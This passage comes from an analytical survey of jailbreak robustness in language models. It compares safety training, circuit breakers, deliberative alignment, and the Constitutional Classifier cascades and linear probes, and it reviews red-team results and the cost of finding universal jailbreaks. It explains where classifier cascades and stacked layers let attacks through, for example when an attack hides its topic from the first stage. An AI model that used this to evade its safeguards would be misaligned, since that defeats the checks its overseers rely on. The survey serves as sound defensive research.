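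The combined method's bigger advantage may be that it needs far less computation than an earlier method that searched for attacks in text. It needed about nine times as much computation as plain refusal training, while the earlier method needed more than 6,500 times as much. *MixAT* (2025) reports that training on both continuous disturbances and text attacks protects against a wider range of attacks than training on either alone.

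A limit on the size of *δ* still doesn't correspond exactly to what an attacker can write. Some texts may push the activations past the limit. The developer may also waste effort on disturbances that no text could produce. Sheshadri and colleagues found ways to jailbreak their own Llama-3 model by hand, though they described it as relatively difficult.

### Circuit breakers

A different approach targets the harmful output rather than trying to cover every attack. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that an attacker can use countless prompts, but the model has to pass through recognisably harmful internal states to produce a harmful answer. If training makes those states unusable, the wording of the attack should no longer matter.

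The method uses two sets of examples and a frozen copy of the original model. On harmful answers, training pushes the new model's internal states away from the copy's until the two are unrelated (the cosine of the angle between them is zero or less). On ordinary conversations, training keeps the new model's states as close to the copy's as it can. Training starts with nearly all the weight on the first goal and ends with equal weight on both. If the trained model starts explaining how to hot-wire a car, its answer should soon break down into nonsense or a refusal.

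In the first tests, circuit breakers cut the average success rate across ten conditions, one of them with no attack, from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% for a model from the French company Mistral. Scores for following instructions barely changed. An adversarially trained version of the Mistral model still had an average success rate of 31.7%, and its score for following instructions fell from 7.60 to 6.00 out of 10. Circuit breakers did increase unnecessary refusals. In a test on real user conversations, the Llama model's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, or about 40 more refusals per thousand. For a company with millions of customers, that could matter more than a small change in a benchmark score.

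Later tests of circuit breakers were much less favourable. A month after the original paper, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate for an attack on the numerical form of the input, which requires access to the model's weights. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested circuit breakers and 11 other defences with attacks adapted to each. They also reached 100% against circuit breakers on a standard set of harmful requests, and got past most of the 12 defences more than 90% of the time. Most of the original papers on these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

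*D-Judge* (2026) tested circuit breakers against five multi-turn attacks, a setting the original work had not covered. Circuit breakers cut the average success rate on Llama-3-8B from 45.6% to 17.0%, and adding a method that rewrites the model's outputs reduced it to 3.0%. These findings are consistent if circuit breakers stop many existing attacks but fail against one designed to defeat them. That protects against casual misuse, but it doesn't answer the claim about determined attackers.

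### Training models to reason over a safety policy

Both of those methods work on a model's internal states. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) instead describes training a model to learn the text of a safety policy and reason about it before answering. OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gives the model test requests along with the relevant parts of the policy, and collects responses whose reasoning refers to the policy. It removes the policy text from these examples and trains the model on what remains, so that the model learns to recall the rules without being given them. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards responses that a second model, which has access to the policy, rates highly.

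Reasoning before answering addresses several of the proposed causes of failure. The model uses its full ability to read and reason when deciding whether to refuse, which is close to what Wei and colleagues meant by safety-capability parity. In an example from OpenAI, its o1 model decodes a disguised request, recognises the attempt to trick it and refuses. The decision also no longer depends on the first few words of the answer, because the reasoning comes first.

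OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and leading models from Anthropic and Google while refusing fewer harmless requests. If so, the method improved two measures that usually trade off against each other. But it uses more computation, since the model generates reasoning before it answers.

Reasoning for longer can help a model resist attacks it wasn't specifically trained against. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) found that when OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned for longer, the share of successful attacks often fell towards zero, though with important exceptions. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang et al., 2025) found a similar benefit in smaller open models, but longer reasoning made them less robust if the intermediate steps were exposed. *Get RICH or Die Scaling*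 (2025) found that longer reasoning helps most when training has already made a model fairly robust, so it doesn't replace that training.

The method may also lose much of its strength when developers copy it by training smaller models on the reasoning of larger ones. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained smaller models on the policy reasoning of open reasoning models. These students learned to reason about safety but kept some of their earlier unsafe behaviour. Their unsafe responses were statistically closer than their safe ones to what the model would have produced before this training, which suggests that the training had masked the old behaviour without removing it. For many of the requests that a student failed, more than half of its eight responses were safe.

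The loss of usefulness could be severe. A student model with 14 billion parameters lost between 48% and 57% of its general ability when it learned from the smallest teacher. Pathmanathan and Huang reduced successful attacks by roughly 28% to 35% by generating eight responses and choosing the one least like the original model's, but this lowered performance by a further 8% or so on a mathematics test and about 11% on a knowledge test. These findings limit how far the good results for o1 apply to other models. They don't show that OpenAI's own models have the same weakness, because OpenAI trains large models on their own reasoning.

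### The reply that newer training works

Defenders of training can fairly object that much of the pessimistic evidence comes from old models or small ones that researchers modified on a limited budget. A large developer can run the attacker's search continuously during training, which the min-max formula requires and earlier methods mostly failed to do. In criticising weaker defences, Nasr and colleagues note that adversarial training in image research produced meaningful robustness only when the attacks were optimised inside the training loop.

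*GPT-Red* (2026) is the best example of this approach for language models. It trains an attacking model and a varied group of defending models together with reinforcement learning, so that each side keeps facing the other's latest behaviour. The defenders became more robust on held-out tests, and those trained against an attacker that was also learning improved fastest and ended up the most robust. This is good evidence that the quality of the inner search for attacks matters, and that more computation can improve it. However, the defender in the main experiments started from a smaller GPT-5 series model, so the result doesn't directly measure the robustness of any company's strongest product.

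The weak point of training against an attacking model is the variety of its attacks. If the attacker settles on a few approaches, the defenders learn to resist those and little else. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) found that an attacker trained alone gradually narrowed to a few themes, whereas a single model trained to play both attacker and defender produced more diverse attacks. *GPT-Red* similarly reports that using several defenders instead of one made the attacks more diverse. These methods improve the search for attacks, but it is still unknown how much of the range of possible attacks the search covers. Nasr and colleagues also caution that this sort of training protects against the kinds of attack it includes.

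In 2023, a small collection of fixed attacks could defeat two leading models on every request in the main test. In the 2026 tests by the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, three newer models resisted most attacks, and fixed disguises hardly worked. The two studies counted successes differently, so their results can't be used to quantify the improvement, but it seems too large to come only from the difference in counting. The claim that safety training achieves nothing against attackers is false, but the institute's results support the critics' narrower claim that an attacker who keeps searching and adapting will find an attack that works.

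*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) warns against reading too much into such trends. It argues that attacks on language models are less clearly defined than attacks on image classifiers and harder to prevent and evaluate, and that progress was slow even on the simpler image problem. The title overstates the case for the models of 2026. The point about evaluation is harder to dismiss, because 12 published defences turned out to be much weaker than their original tests suggested.

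### Whether impossibility proofs apply to deployed systems

A few researchers go further and try to prove that full robustness is impossible. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem (roughly, that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement in mathematics) and concludes that no robust set of guardrails can block every undesirable prompt. It counts cleaned training data, safety training and external controls as guardrails, so its conclusion, if correct, also applies to layered systems.

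Such a result must depend on the system remaining useful, because a chatbot that refuses everything can't be jailbroken. A commercial model also accepts inputs only up to some maximum length, so the number of possible inputs is finite. A complete list of the ones to block therefore exists in principle, but it would be far too long for anyone to compile. The obstacle for a deployed system is the size of that list and the resources needed to compile it, and a theorem about what finite rules can prove is of little help in assessing either.

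*The Alignment Trap* (2025) sets out five barriers, including the difficulty of finding a safe model and of checking that it is safe. It treats a requirement of zero errors separately from one that allows a small error. The second is closer to the standards people apply to real products. But a small average error offers little protection against someone who is looking for the failures, which is why the min-max formula contains a maximum.

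A proof that some successful attack exists doesn't show that anyone can find it. Every encryption key can be guessed in principle, but encryption is still useful because guessing a good key would take longer than anyone has. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence could be secure in this way, but they distinguish it from one that a few days of computing can defeat. No safety-training method has come with evidence that finding a successful attack would be infeasible. The experiments are therefore a better reason for pessimism than the theorems, and they leave room for a provider to make the search harder, for example by closing the accounts of people who keep trying.

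## The view that layered safeguards now make attacks costly

A provider can make a successful attack harder to find by placing separate detectors around a model, even if the model itself is no more robust. The attacker then has to get the model to produce harmful material, keep the detectors from recognising it, and still get an answer accurate enough to use. These aims tend to conflict. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of very difficult science questions, but only 32.3% and 49% when the questions were put through two jailbreaks that could evade detectors. An attacker using these jailbreaks would therefore get much less accurate answers, although the gap between the two scores suggests that a better jailbreak might reduce accuracy less.

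Detectors also let a company focus on one subject, such as chemical weapons, whereas safety training has to cover every kind of harmful request. The company can retrain a detector soon after someone finds a way through, or make it stricter, without changing the main model. Supporters of layered safeguards generally accept that some attack will still work, but they argue that finding it now takes more time, skill and money than most would-be attackers have. Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence for this, but it was testing its own system.

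### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described an input classifier and an output classifier, both language models that Anthropic trained further for this single task. The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary English about what to block and what to allow. In an example from Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the rules allow recipes for mustard but not recipes for mustard gas. The rules about harmless content matter as much as the others, because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry might learn to block chemistry in general.

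The researchers then turned the rules into training examples. They had a model without safety training write requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. They translated and paraphrased these examples, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and used a language model to generate further attacks. Contractors supplied ordinary requests, which taught the classifiers what not to block. Since the examples come from the written rules, Anthropic can respond to a new danger by editing the rules and generating more data, without waiting for real cases of misuse.

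The output classifier works while the model is writing. After each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and if the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off at that point. To teach it to judge unfinished answers, the researchers minimised this loss:

*L* = *λ* · *L*_text + Σ over *k* of *L*_class(*y*, *p*_k)

Here *y* is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and *p*_k is the classifier's estimate after the first *k* tokens. *L*_class grows as the estimate moves away from *y*, and the sum covers every position in the answer. *L*_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. It stabilizes training, and *λ* sets its weight.

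A live system can't take back a decision to stop, so during training the researchers gradually replaced each estimate with the highest one so far. Suppose the estimates for a harmless answer are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5. The system would stop at the second token, and the user would never see the third. Under the highest-so-far rule, training penalizes the classifier for the 0.7 at every later token too, so it learns not to raise its estimate until it is confident.

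### Three tests of the first system

Anthropic tested the system in a red-team trial, an automated test and a public challenge. The system versions and grading rules differed between tests, so the results can't be combined into a single success rate.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to the red-team trial, and about 183 took an active part over two months. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An automated grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards, and passed it if it scored at least half as well. None of the 113 reports participants submitted passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required as much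 detail as the unprotected model gave, no report passed on more than five.

The prototype that achieved this was impractical to deploy. It refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and Anthropic said it also needed a lot of computing power, without giving a figure. In other respects the test favoured the attackers, who knew how the system was built and were told which of their answers had passed. Even so, many of the best reports scored well mainly by exploiting the grader with long or loosely relevant answers, which the researchers thought were much less useful than their scores suggested.

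One report initially seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but a software fault had let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged the output. Sharma and colleagues attributed this to the deployment rather than the classifier, which is fair as a judgement of the method, though an attacker would still have had the answers.

The software developer Simon Willison objected to making universal jailbreaks the target, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without expertise needs reliable help with nearly all of them. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting the necessary detail at each of ten independent steps, and partial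 answers are useless, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But a trained chemist who is stuck on one step needs only one answer, so Willison's objection is much stronger for skilled attackers than for the novices Anthropic had in mind.

To compare safety training with classifiers directly, the researchers also ran a random tenth of the participants' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. So safety training stopped about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and the classifiers stopped about 96% of the rest. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that classifiers can stop attacks that safety training misses. It somewhat overstates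 their effectiveness, though, because their refusal rate was so high. The 14% is also a poor measure of safety training, because participants had often changed the questions so much to avoid the classifiers that even an unprotected model gave little harmful detail.

The automated test had no human participants, so it did not measure hours of human effort. Anthropic built new classifiers on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with rules about chemical weapons, and generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts. The success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. Sharma and colleagues reported a similar improvement on 5,681 held-out attempts that used techniques missing from the classifiers' training data. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Refusals rose more noticeably for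 questions about chemistry. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

These classifiers were practical to deploy, unlike the prototype. The test's weakness is that its prompts were fixed in advance. Some targeted classifier-guarded systems in general, but none could change in response to a refusal. Nasr and colleagues had found that defences with excellent results on fixed attacks often fail against adaptive ones.

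Participants could adapt their attacks in the public challenge, which ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and used eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, the same number that got past the first question, and estimated that they spent 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one, and it paid the four a total of $55,000. It did not report a refusal rate or computing overhead for the version used in the challenge.

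The public therefore found in a week what 183 selected participants had not found in two months. The two systems differed, and the earlier one refused much more readily, but the challenge shows that classifiers of this kind can be beaten. The result fits better with the claim that safeguards make attacks take more effort, since more than 300 people tried and one clearly succeeded. However, the 3,700 hours include everyone's failed attempts, so they don't show how long the winner took.

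Anthropic pointed out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and update the classifiers when it found a weakness. Both points are reasonable, but real attackers have more than a week and don't report what they find.

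### What the successor changed

After further testing, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the first system had a design weakness. One classifier checked the prompt and the other checked the answer, but some attacks could be recognised only from the two together. They replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt first and then, as the model writes its answer, checks both together. The change more than halved the rate at which red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run than the pair.

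A two-stage cascade reduces the compute needed. The first classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more compute and decides whether to block them. Because the first classifier never blocks an exchange by itself, it can tolerate many false alarms. In the original version of this cascade, it used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second classifier and passed on about 10% of the traffic. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the average is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it.

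The final system replaced the lightweight classifier with a linear probe, which adds almost no computation. The probe takes the internal activations that the model computes anyway, multiplies them by a set of learned weights and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that such a probe could match a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model it guards. In an example from the later paper, a probe on a Google model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

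A probe can give a single odd token a very high score, so the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training. Suppose one token scores 8 and the other 15 each score −2, on a scale where 0 means a 50% chance of harm. The score of 8 alone would imply a probability above 99.9%, and the system would cut off what may be a harmless answer. The average score is −1.4, which implies a probability of about 20%.

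The other difficulty was that each training example had one label for the whole exchange. A harmful answer may start with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring them as harmless. The researchers instead weighted each position by *e* raised to the power of its averaged score. Positions the probe scores as harmless then count for very little, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange still brings a heavy penalty.

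In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system decides using a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, or about one in 110 of the exchanges sent to the classifier. Because the probe uses almost no compute, average compute falls from 0.43 units to about 0.055, consistent with the eightfold saving the researchers reported.

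The researchers compared four designs, including their own version of the first system. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Refusals of real traffic |
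|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks for the first design and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found one for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, with rewards of up to $35,000. They found only one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreak.

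The counts are too small to show that the final system is the most robust of the four. At the first design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the first design's rate, which is better evidence that reading the question and answer together helps. This comparison is also imperfect, because the researchers changed the reward scheme and half of the questions before testing the last two designs.

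A footnote to the paper reports a more serious problem for this view. No participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The participants' failure was therefore a poor guide to what the best attackers could do against that design, and the same may be true of the final system.

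The saving in compute is much better established. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 classifiers. The claimed improvement in refusals is less certain. Anthropic describes an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the small sample in the earlier study. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their version of the first design on real traffic, the refusal rate was only 0.073%, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two designs just before it.

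In this narrow area, the running cost of the defence fell by a factor of more than 20 while attacks seem to have become harder to find. This does not fit well with the Second Key Update's suggestion that attacks are getting cheaper relative to defences. The comparison leaves out researchers' salaries and thousands of hours of red-teaming, but a company pays for those once per system and pays the running cost on every exchange.

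### When layers multiply

Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks let through only 0.1% if their misses are independent. Suppose instead that 5% of attacks exploit a weakness that all three layers share, and that each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall. Each must then miss a fraction *q* of the other 95%, where 0.05 + 0.95*q* = 0.10, so *q* is about 0.053. The share of attacks that get past all three is

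0.05 + 0.95 × *q*³ ≈ 0.0501

or about 5%, which is 50 times the figure for independent layers. If an attacker keeps trying new attacks picked at random, the average number needed falls from 1,000 to about 20.

Testing the layers one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each still stops 90% of attacks. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would only reduce the share of attacks that get through from 5.01% to 5.00%, while halving the shared weakness would roughly halve it. A company should therefore invest in a different kind of detector before adding another of the same kind. The software fault in the red-team trial is a real example of a shared weakness, because it let text reach the user after an alarm no matter how good the classifiers were.

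Misses roughly add, rather than multiply, across the two stages of Anthropic's cascade. The system blocks an exchange only if the first stage escalates it and the second stage then rejects it, so an attack succeeds if it gets past either one. Two independent stages that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 19%, so the first stage has to be very sensitive. If it misses only 1%, the total falls to about 11%, most of which comes from the second stage. A cascade saves money and avoids unnecessary refusals, but it can't catch an attack that its first stage misses. The refusals that Anthropic trained into the model are a separate layer, and misses do multiply between that layer and the cascade, to the extent that the two fail on different attacks.

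Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that a probe and an external classifier fail on different attacks. They used the detectors to score about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming and compared the resulting rankings. The probe and the external classifier agreed less than two external classifiers did. Combining the probe with the external classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two external classifiers, although the second pair needed more compute.

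This is consistent with the probe picking up signals that the others miss. But the researchers chose the weights for each combination on the same data they used to test it, which tends to exaggerate the benefit, though equal weights did nearly as well. All the detectors were also trained on examples generated from the same rules, so they could all miss a kind of harm that the rules overlook. And the exchanges were old, so their writers had no chance to look for an attack that would beat the new combination.

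Account checks and monitoring may be more independent of the model than another classifier is, because they use different information. Someone who fails 500 times leaves a record, even if no detector flags attempt 501. The calculation for a single attack doesn't account for that record, and neither do most red-team trials, which let participants fail as often as they like without losing access.

### OpenAI's and Google's safeguards

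OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bases safeguards on a model's capabilities and requires additional protection for any model the company treats as "High" in biological and chemical capability. OpenAI applied this label to ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that could browse the web and run code, while acknowledging in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the risk warranted it. By July 2026 the label covered much more of the company's range. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies it to all three models in the family, including the cheapest, and describes safeguards adapted to each model's abilities.

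OpenAI also uses two stages of classifiers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the system that OpenAI introduced with ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 first uses a fast classifier to check whether an exchange is about biology, and only exchanges about biology go to a second check that uses more compute. Anthropic's first stage instead checks for signs of a jailbreak or of harmful content.

A topic filter's task is simpler because it doesn't have to recognise an attack or judge anyone's intentions. But it sends every biology question, including students' homework, to the second stage, which is practical only if biology is a small part of the traffic. Because this is also a cascade, an attack that hides its subject from the first stage never reaches the second.

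In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reported that the model responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to prompts from human red-teamers while refusing fewer harmless requests. In a separate post before the launch, OpenAI described three measures: training the model to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests more reliably, using monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity, and at first restricting the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers. These measures don't show how well OpenAI's biological safeguards work, but they use the same combination of trained refusals, monitoring and access controls.

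Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, sets out a similar range of measures: model training, runtime safeguards, monitoring and account enforcement after launch, and a trusted-access scheme called the Fairwind Program. Google evaluates the safeguards for both coverage and adversarial robustness, with separate evaluations for chemical and biological harm and for cybersecurity. Distinguishing coverage from robustness is useful because a filter might recognise every plainly worded request about a dangerous pathogen but miss a disguised one. Google had already named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information as one of four areas of severe risk in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

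According to their documents, the three companies have converged on much the same layers. The documents are a poor basis for deciding whose layers work best, because each company chooses its own tests and usually compares a new model with its own previous one.

### What outside testers found

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) tried to compare several companies' models on one scale. The researchers ran several hundred thousand automated attack prompts against four leading models under identical conditions. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks, and estimated how much an attacker with their tools would have to spend to find one.

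Researchers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with their method would cost more than $14,000. They broke Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's AI company, for less than $300 each. An attack that worked on Grok in every domain cost $58 to find.

This test is the strongest outside evidence for the view that layered safeguards make attacks costly. The two models that resisted the attacks come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have described their classifier systems in some detail, and FAR.AI attributes the best results to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. The gap between these models and the others is also far too large to be due to chance. But the test can't separate the effect of the layers from that of other factors. Anthropic and OpenAI may also have better safety training,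 and the researchers attacked the finished products, whereas Sharma and colleagues had switched off one safeguard at a time.

Google's result shows that a list of safeguard layers is a poor guide to how well a model resists attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro came from a company with a published safety framework, yet it took few resources to break. Google released Gemini 4 Argon after the test, so the test did not cover the safeguards described in the October report. The test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, comes closer to measuring safety training alone. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, found that attackers with little skill got past its built-in safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts.

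FAR.AI's result for Fable 5 is compatible with that of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which found the same model reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure, because the two tests measured different things. The institute counted individual successes across thousands of harmful aims, while FAR.AI looked for one technique that would work on most requests in a few very dangerous domains. Companies have also put their strictest classifiers on those domains. A model can therefore comply with many ordinary harmful requests and still be hard to break on requests about nerve agents.

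The $14,000 figure also needs some care, because it is an estimate for a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's toolkit, and the researchers deliberately left out some attacks. For some models, they found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. When OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, it added a caution to its alignment results that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. That caution applies equally here. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before and after release, has had expert attackers working on these systems for longer than most. It noted in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the best-protected models now take far more expert effort to break, but that it had still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

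## Does more expert time per jailbreak mean better security?

The main measurement behind the claim that jailbreaks are getting harder comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two leading AI systems released six months apart. Getting a universal jailbreak to work took 10 minutes of expert time on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long. But AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. An expert could still break the better-protected system in about a working day, and it isn't clear how much harder it would be for anyone else to break.

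### What the institute measured

The institute doesn't name the two systems, which came out in 2024 and 2025, or say whether the same company made both. The testers tried to get answers to requests about biological misuse, which is among the most heavily defended subjects. The UK government described the result as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between "model generations", which suggests a change across the industry, but the institute compared only two systems.

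A jailbreak counted as successful if it made the model comply at a high rate with harmful requests it had been trained to refuse. The institute warned that compliance doesn't show whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them. Elsewhere it says that its universal jailbreaks generally produce information nearly as accurate as a similar model would give without safeguards. So the testers probably got substantive answers, but the 40-fold figure measures only the time it took to get them and doesn't measure their quality.

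The testers also did different work on the two systems. They broke the earlier one with a weakness that was already public, but had to develop a new jailbreak for the later one. The 10 minutes therefore exclude the time someone else spent finding the public weakness. If that had taken five hours, the time needed to develop a jailbreak would have risen only from about five hours to seven. Ten minutes was still the relevant figure for anyone attacking the earlier system at the time, because they could use the public weakness too. The comparison is good evidence that a known attack was no longer enough, but much weaker evidence that finding a new one had become 40 times harder.

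The testers were specialists. Davies, who works on the institute's jailbreaking team, said in December 2025 that it had spent two years testing systems with most of the leading companies. It has also had access that ordinary attackers lack. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers received systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations, internal security information and data about its classifiers. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours. It doesn't specify what access its testers had to either system in the comparison, and a difference in access could have changed the ratio in either direction.

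### Later results

In spring 2026 the institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against the use of GPT-5.5 for cyberattacks. OpenAI reported that the testers developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. It succeeded on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including in multi-step tasks where the model uses software tools. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute could not check whether the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration fault.

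The result for Claude Fable 5 two months later was less clear. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the institute reports that its testers found a jailbreak that worked for single questions about cyberattacks within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one. Testing was still under way when Anthropic released the model.

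| System | Subject | What the testers achieved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier unnamed system | Biological misuse | Universal jailbreak, using a public weakness | 10 minutes |
| Later unnamed system | Biological misuse | New universal jailbreak | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyberattacks | Universal jailbreak, including multi-step tasks | 6 hours |
| Claude Fable 5 | Cyberattacks | Answers to single questions | A few hours |
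| Claude Fable 5 | Cyberattacks | Some steps of malicious tasks, but no reliable completion of long ones | About 2 more days |

The institute said that the time it spent on Fable 5 was not a measure of the system's relative robustness and was not directly comparable with its other tests, because it had little time for the test and had to adapt its methods substantially to long tasks. The change of subject from biology to cyberattacks also makes it harder to read the table as a trend. GPT-5.5 took slightly less time to jailbreak than the later system of 2025, but this doesn't show that OpenAI's safeguards were weaker, because a company may protect one subject much better than another.

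The statement that every system had a universal jailbreak was true of the institute's tests up to December 2025, and GPT-5.5 fits it. But at the end of June 2026, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) stated that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for that model. Whether Fable 5 is an exception depends partly on what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker who claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after its launch, while Anthropic denied that the result was a real jailbreak. If the hacker's claim counts, the model lasted only a short time after release; otherwise, how long it would last was still unknown at the end of June.

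### How far two systems can show a trend

The 40-fold rise might partly reflect which two systems the institute compared. Davies reported that, among the latest models from different providers, some took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. Since models available at the same time could differ tenfold, comparing a weak older model with a strong newer one could produce much of the rise even if the typical model had barely changed. The institute has studied more than 30 leading systems, for their abilities as well as their safeguards, and doesn't explain why it chose these two.

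Luck also affects search times. If each time comes from one search with a constant chance of success per minute, two equally hard systems would produce a gap this large or larger (seven hours against 10 minutes, or 42 times as long for the later system) only about 2% of the time, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But under the same assumptions, a 95% confidence interval for the true ratio of average search times runs from about 1.1 to about 1,600. One search per system can therefore support the claim that difficulty rose, but it provides almost no information about how much.

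The measured rise in expert time probably understates how much the safeguards improved, because the testers also gained experience. Davies said that every time defenders made progress, the attackers also developed more sophisticated systems. If the testers became twice as fast between the two tests, the later system would have taken them 14 hours at their earlier level of skill, and the safeguards improved by about twice as much as the times suggest. An unfamiliar kind of test has the opposite effect and makes a model look more robust. Some of the time spent on Fable 5 went into adapting methods to long tasks, so an equally robust model tested next would probably look easier to break.

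There is also no reason to expect expert time to keep rising at the same rate. After another 40-fold increase, a system released six months after the later one would have taken about 280 hours to jailbreak. GPT-5.5 took six hours, although on a different subject. The AI Security Institute attributes the improvement to companies' investment in safeguards. It found that a model's score on a science benchmark accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness in a public attack competition (R² = 0.097), so a more capable model won't necessarily take longer to break unless its developer also puts more work into defending it.

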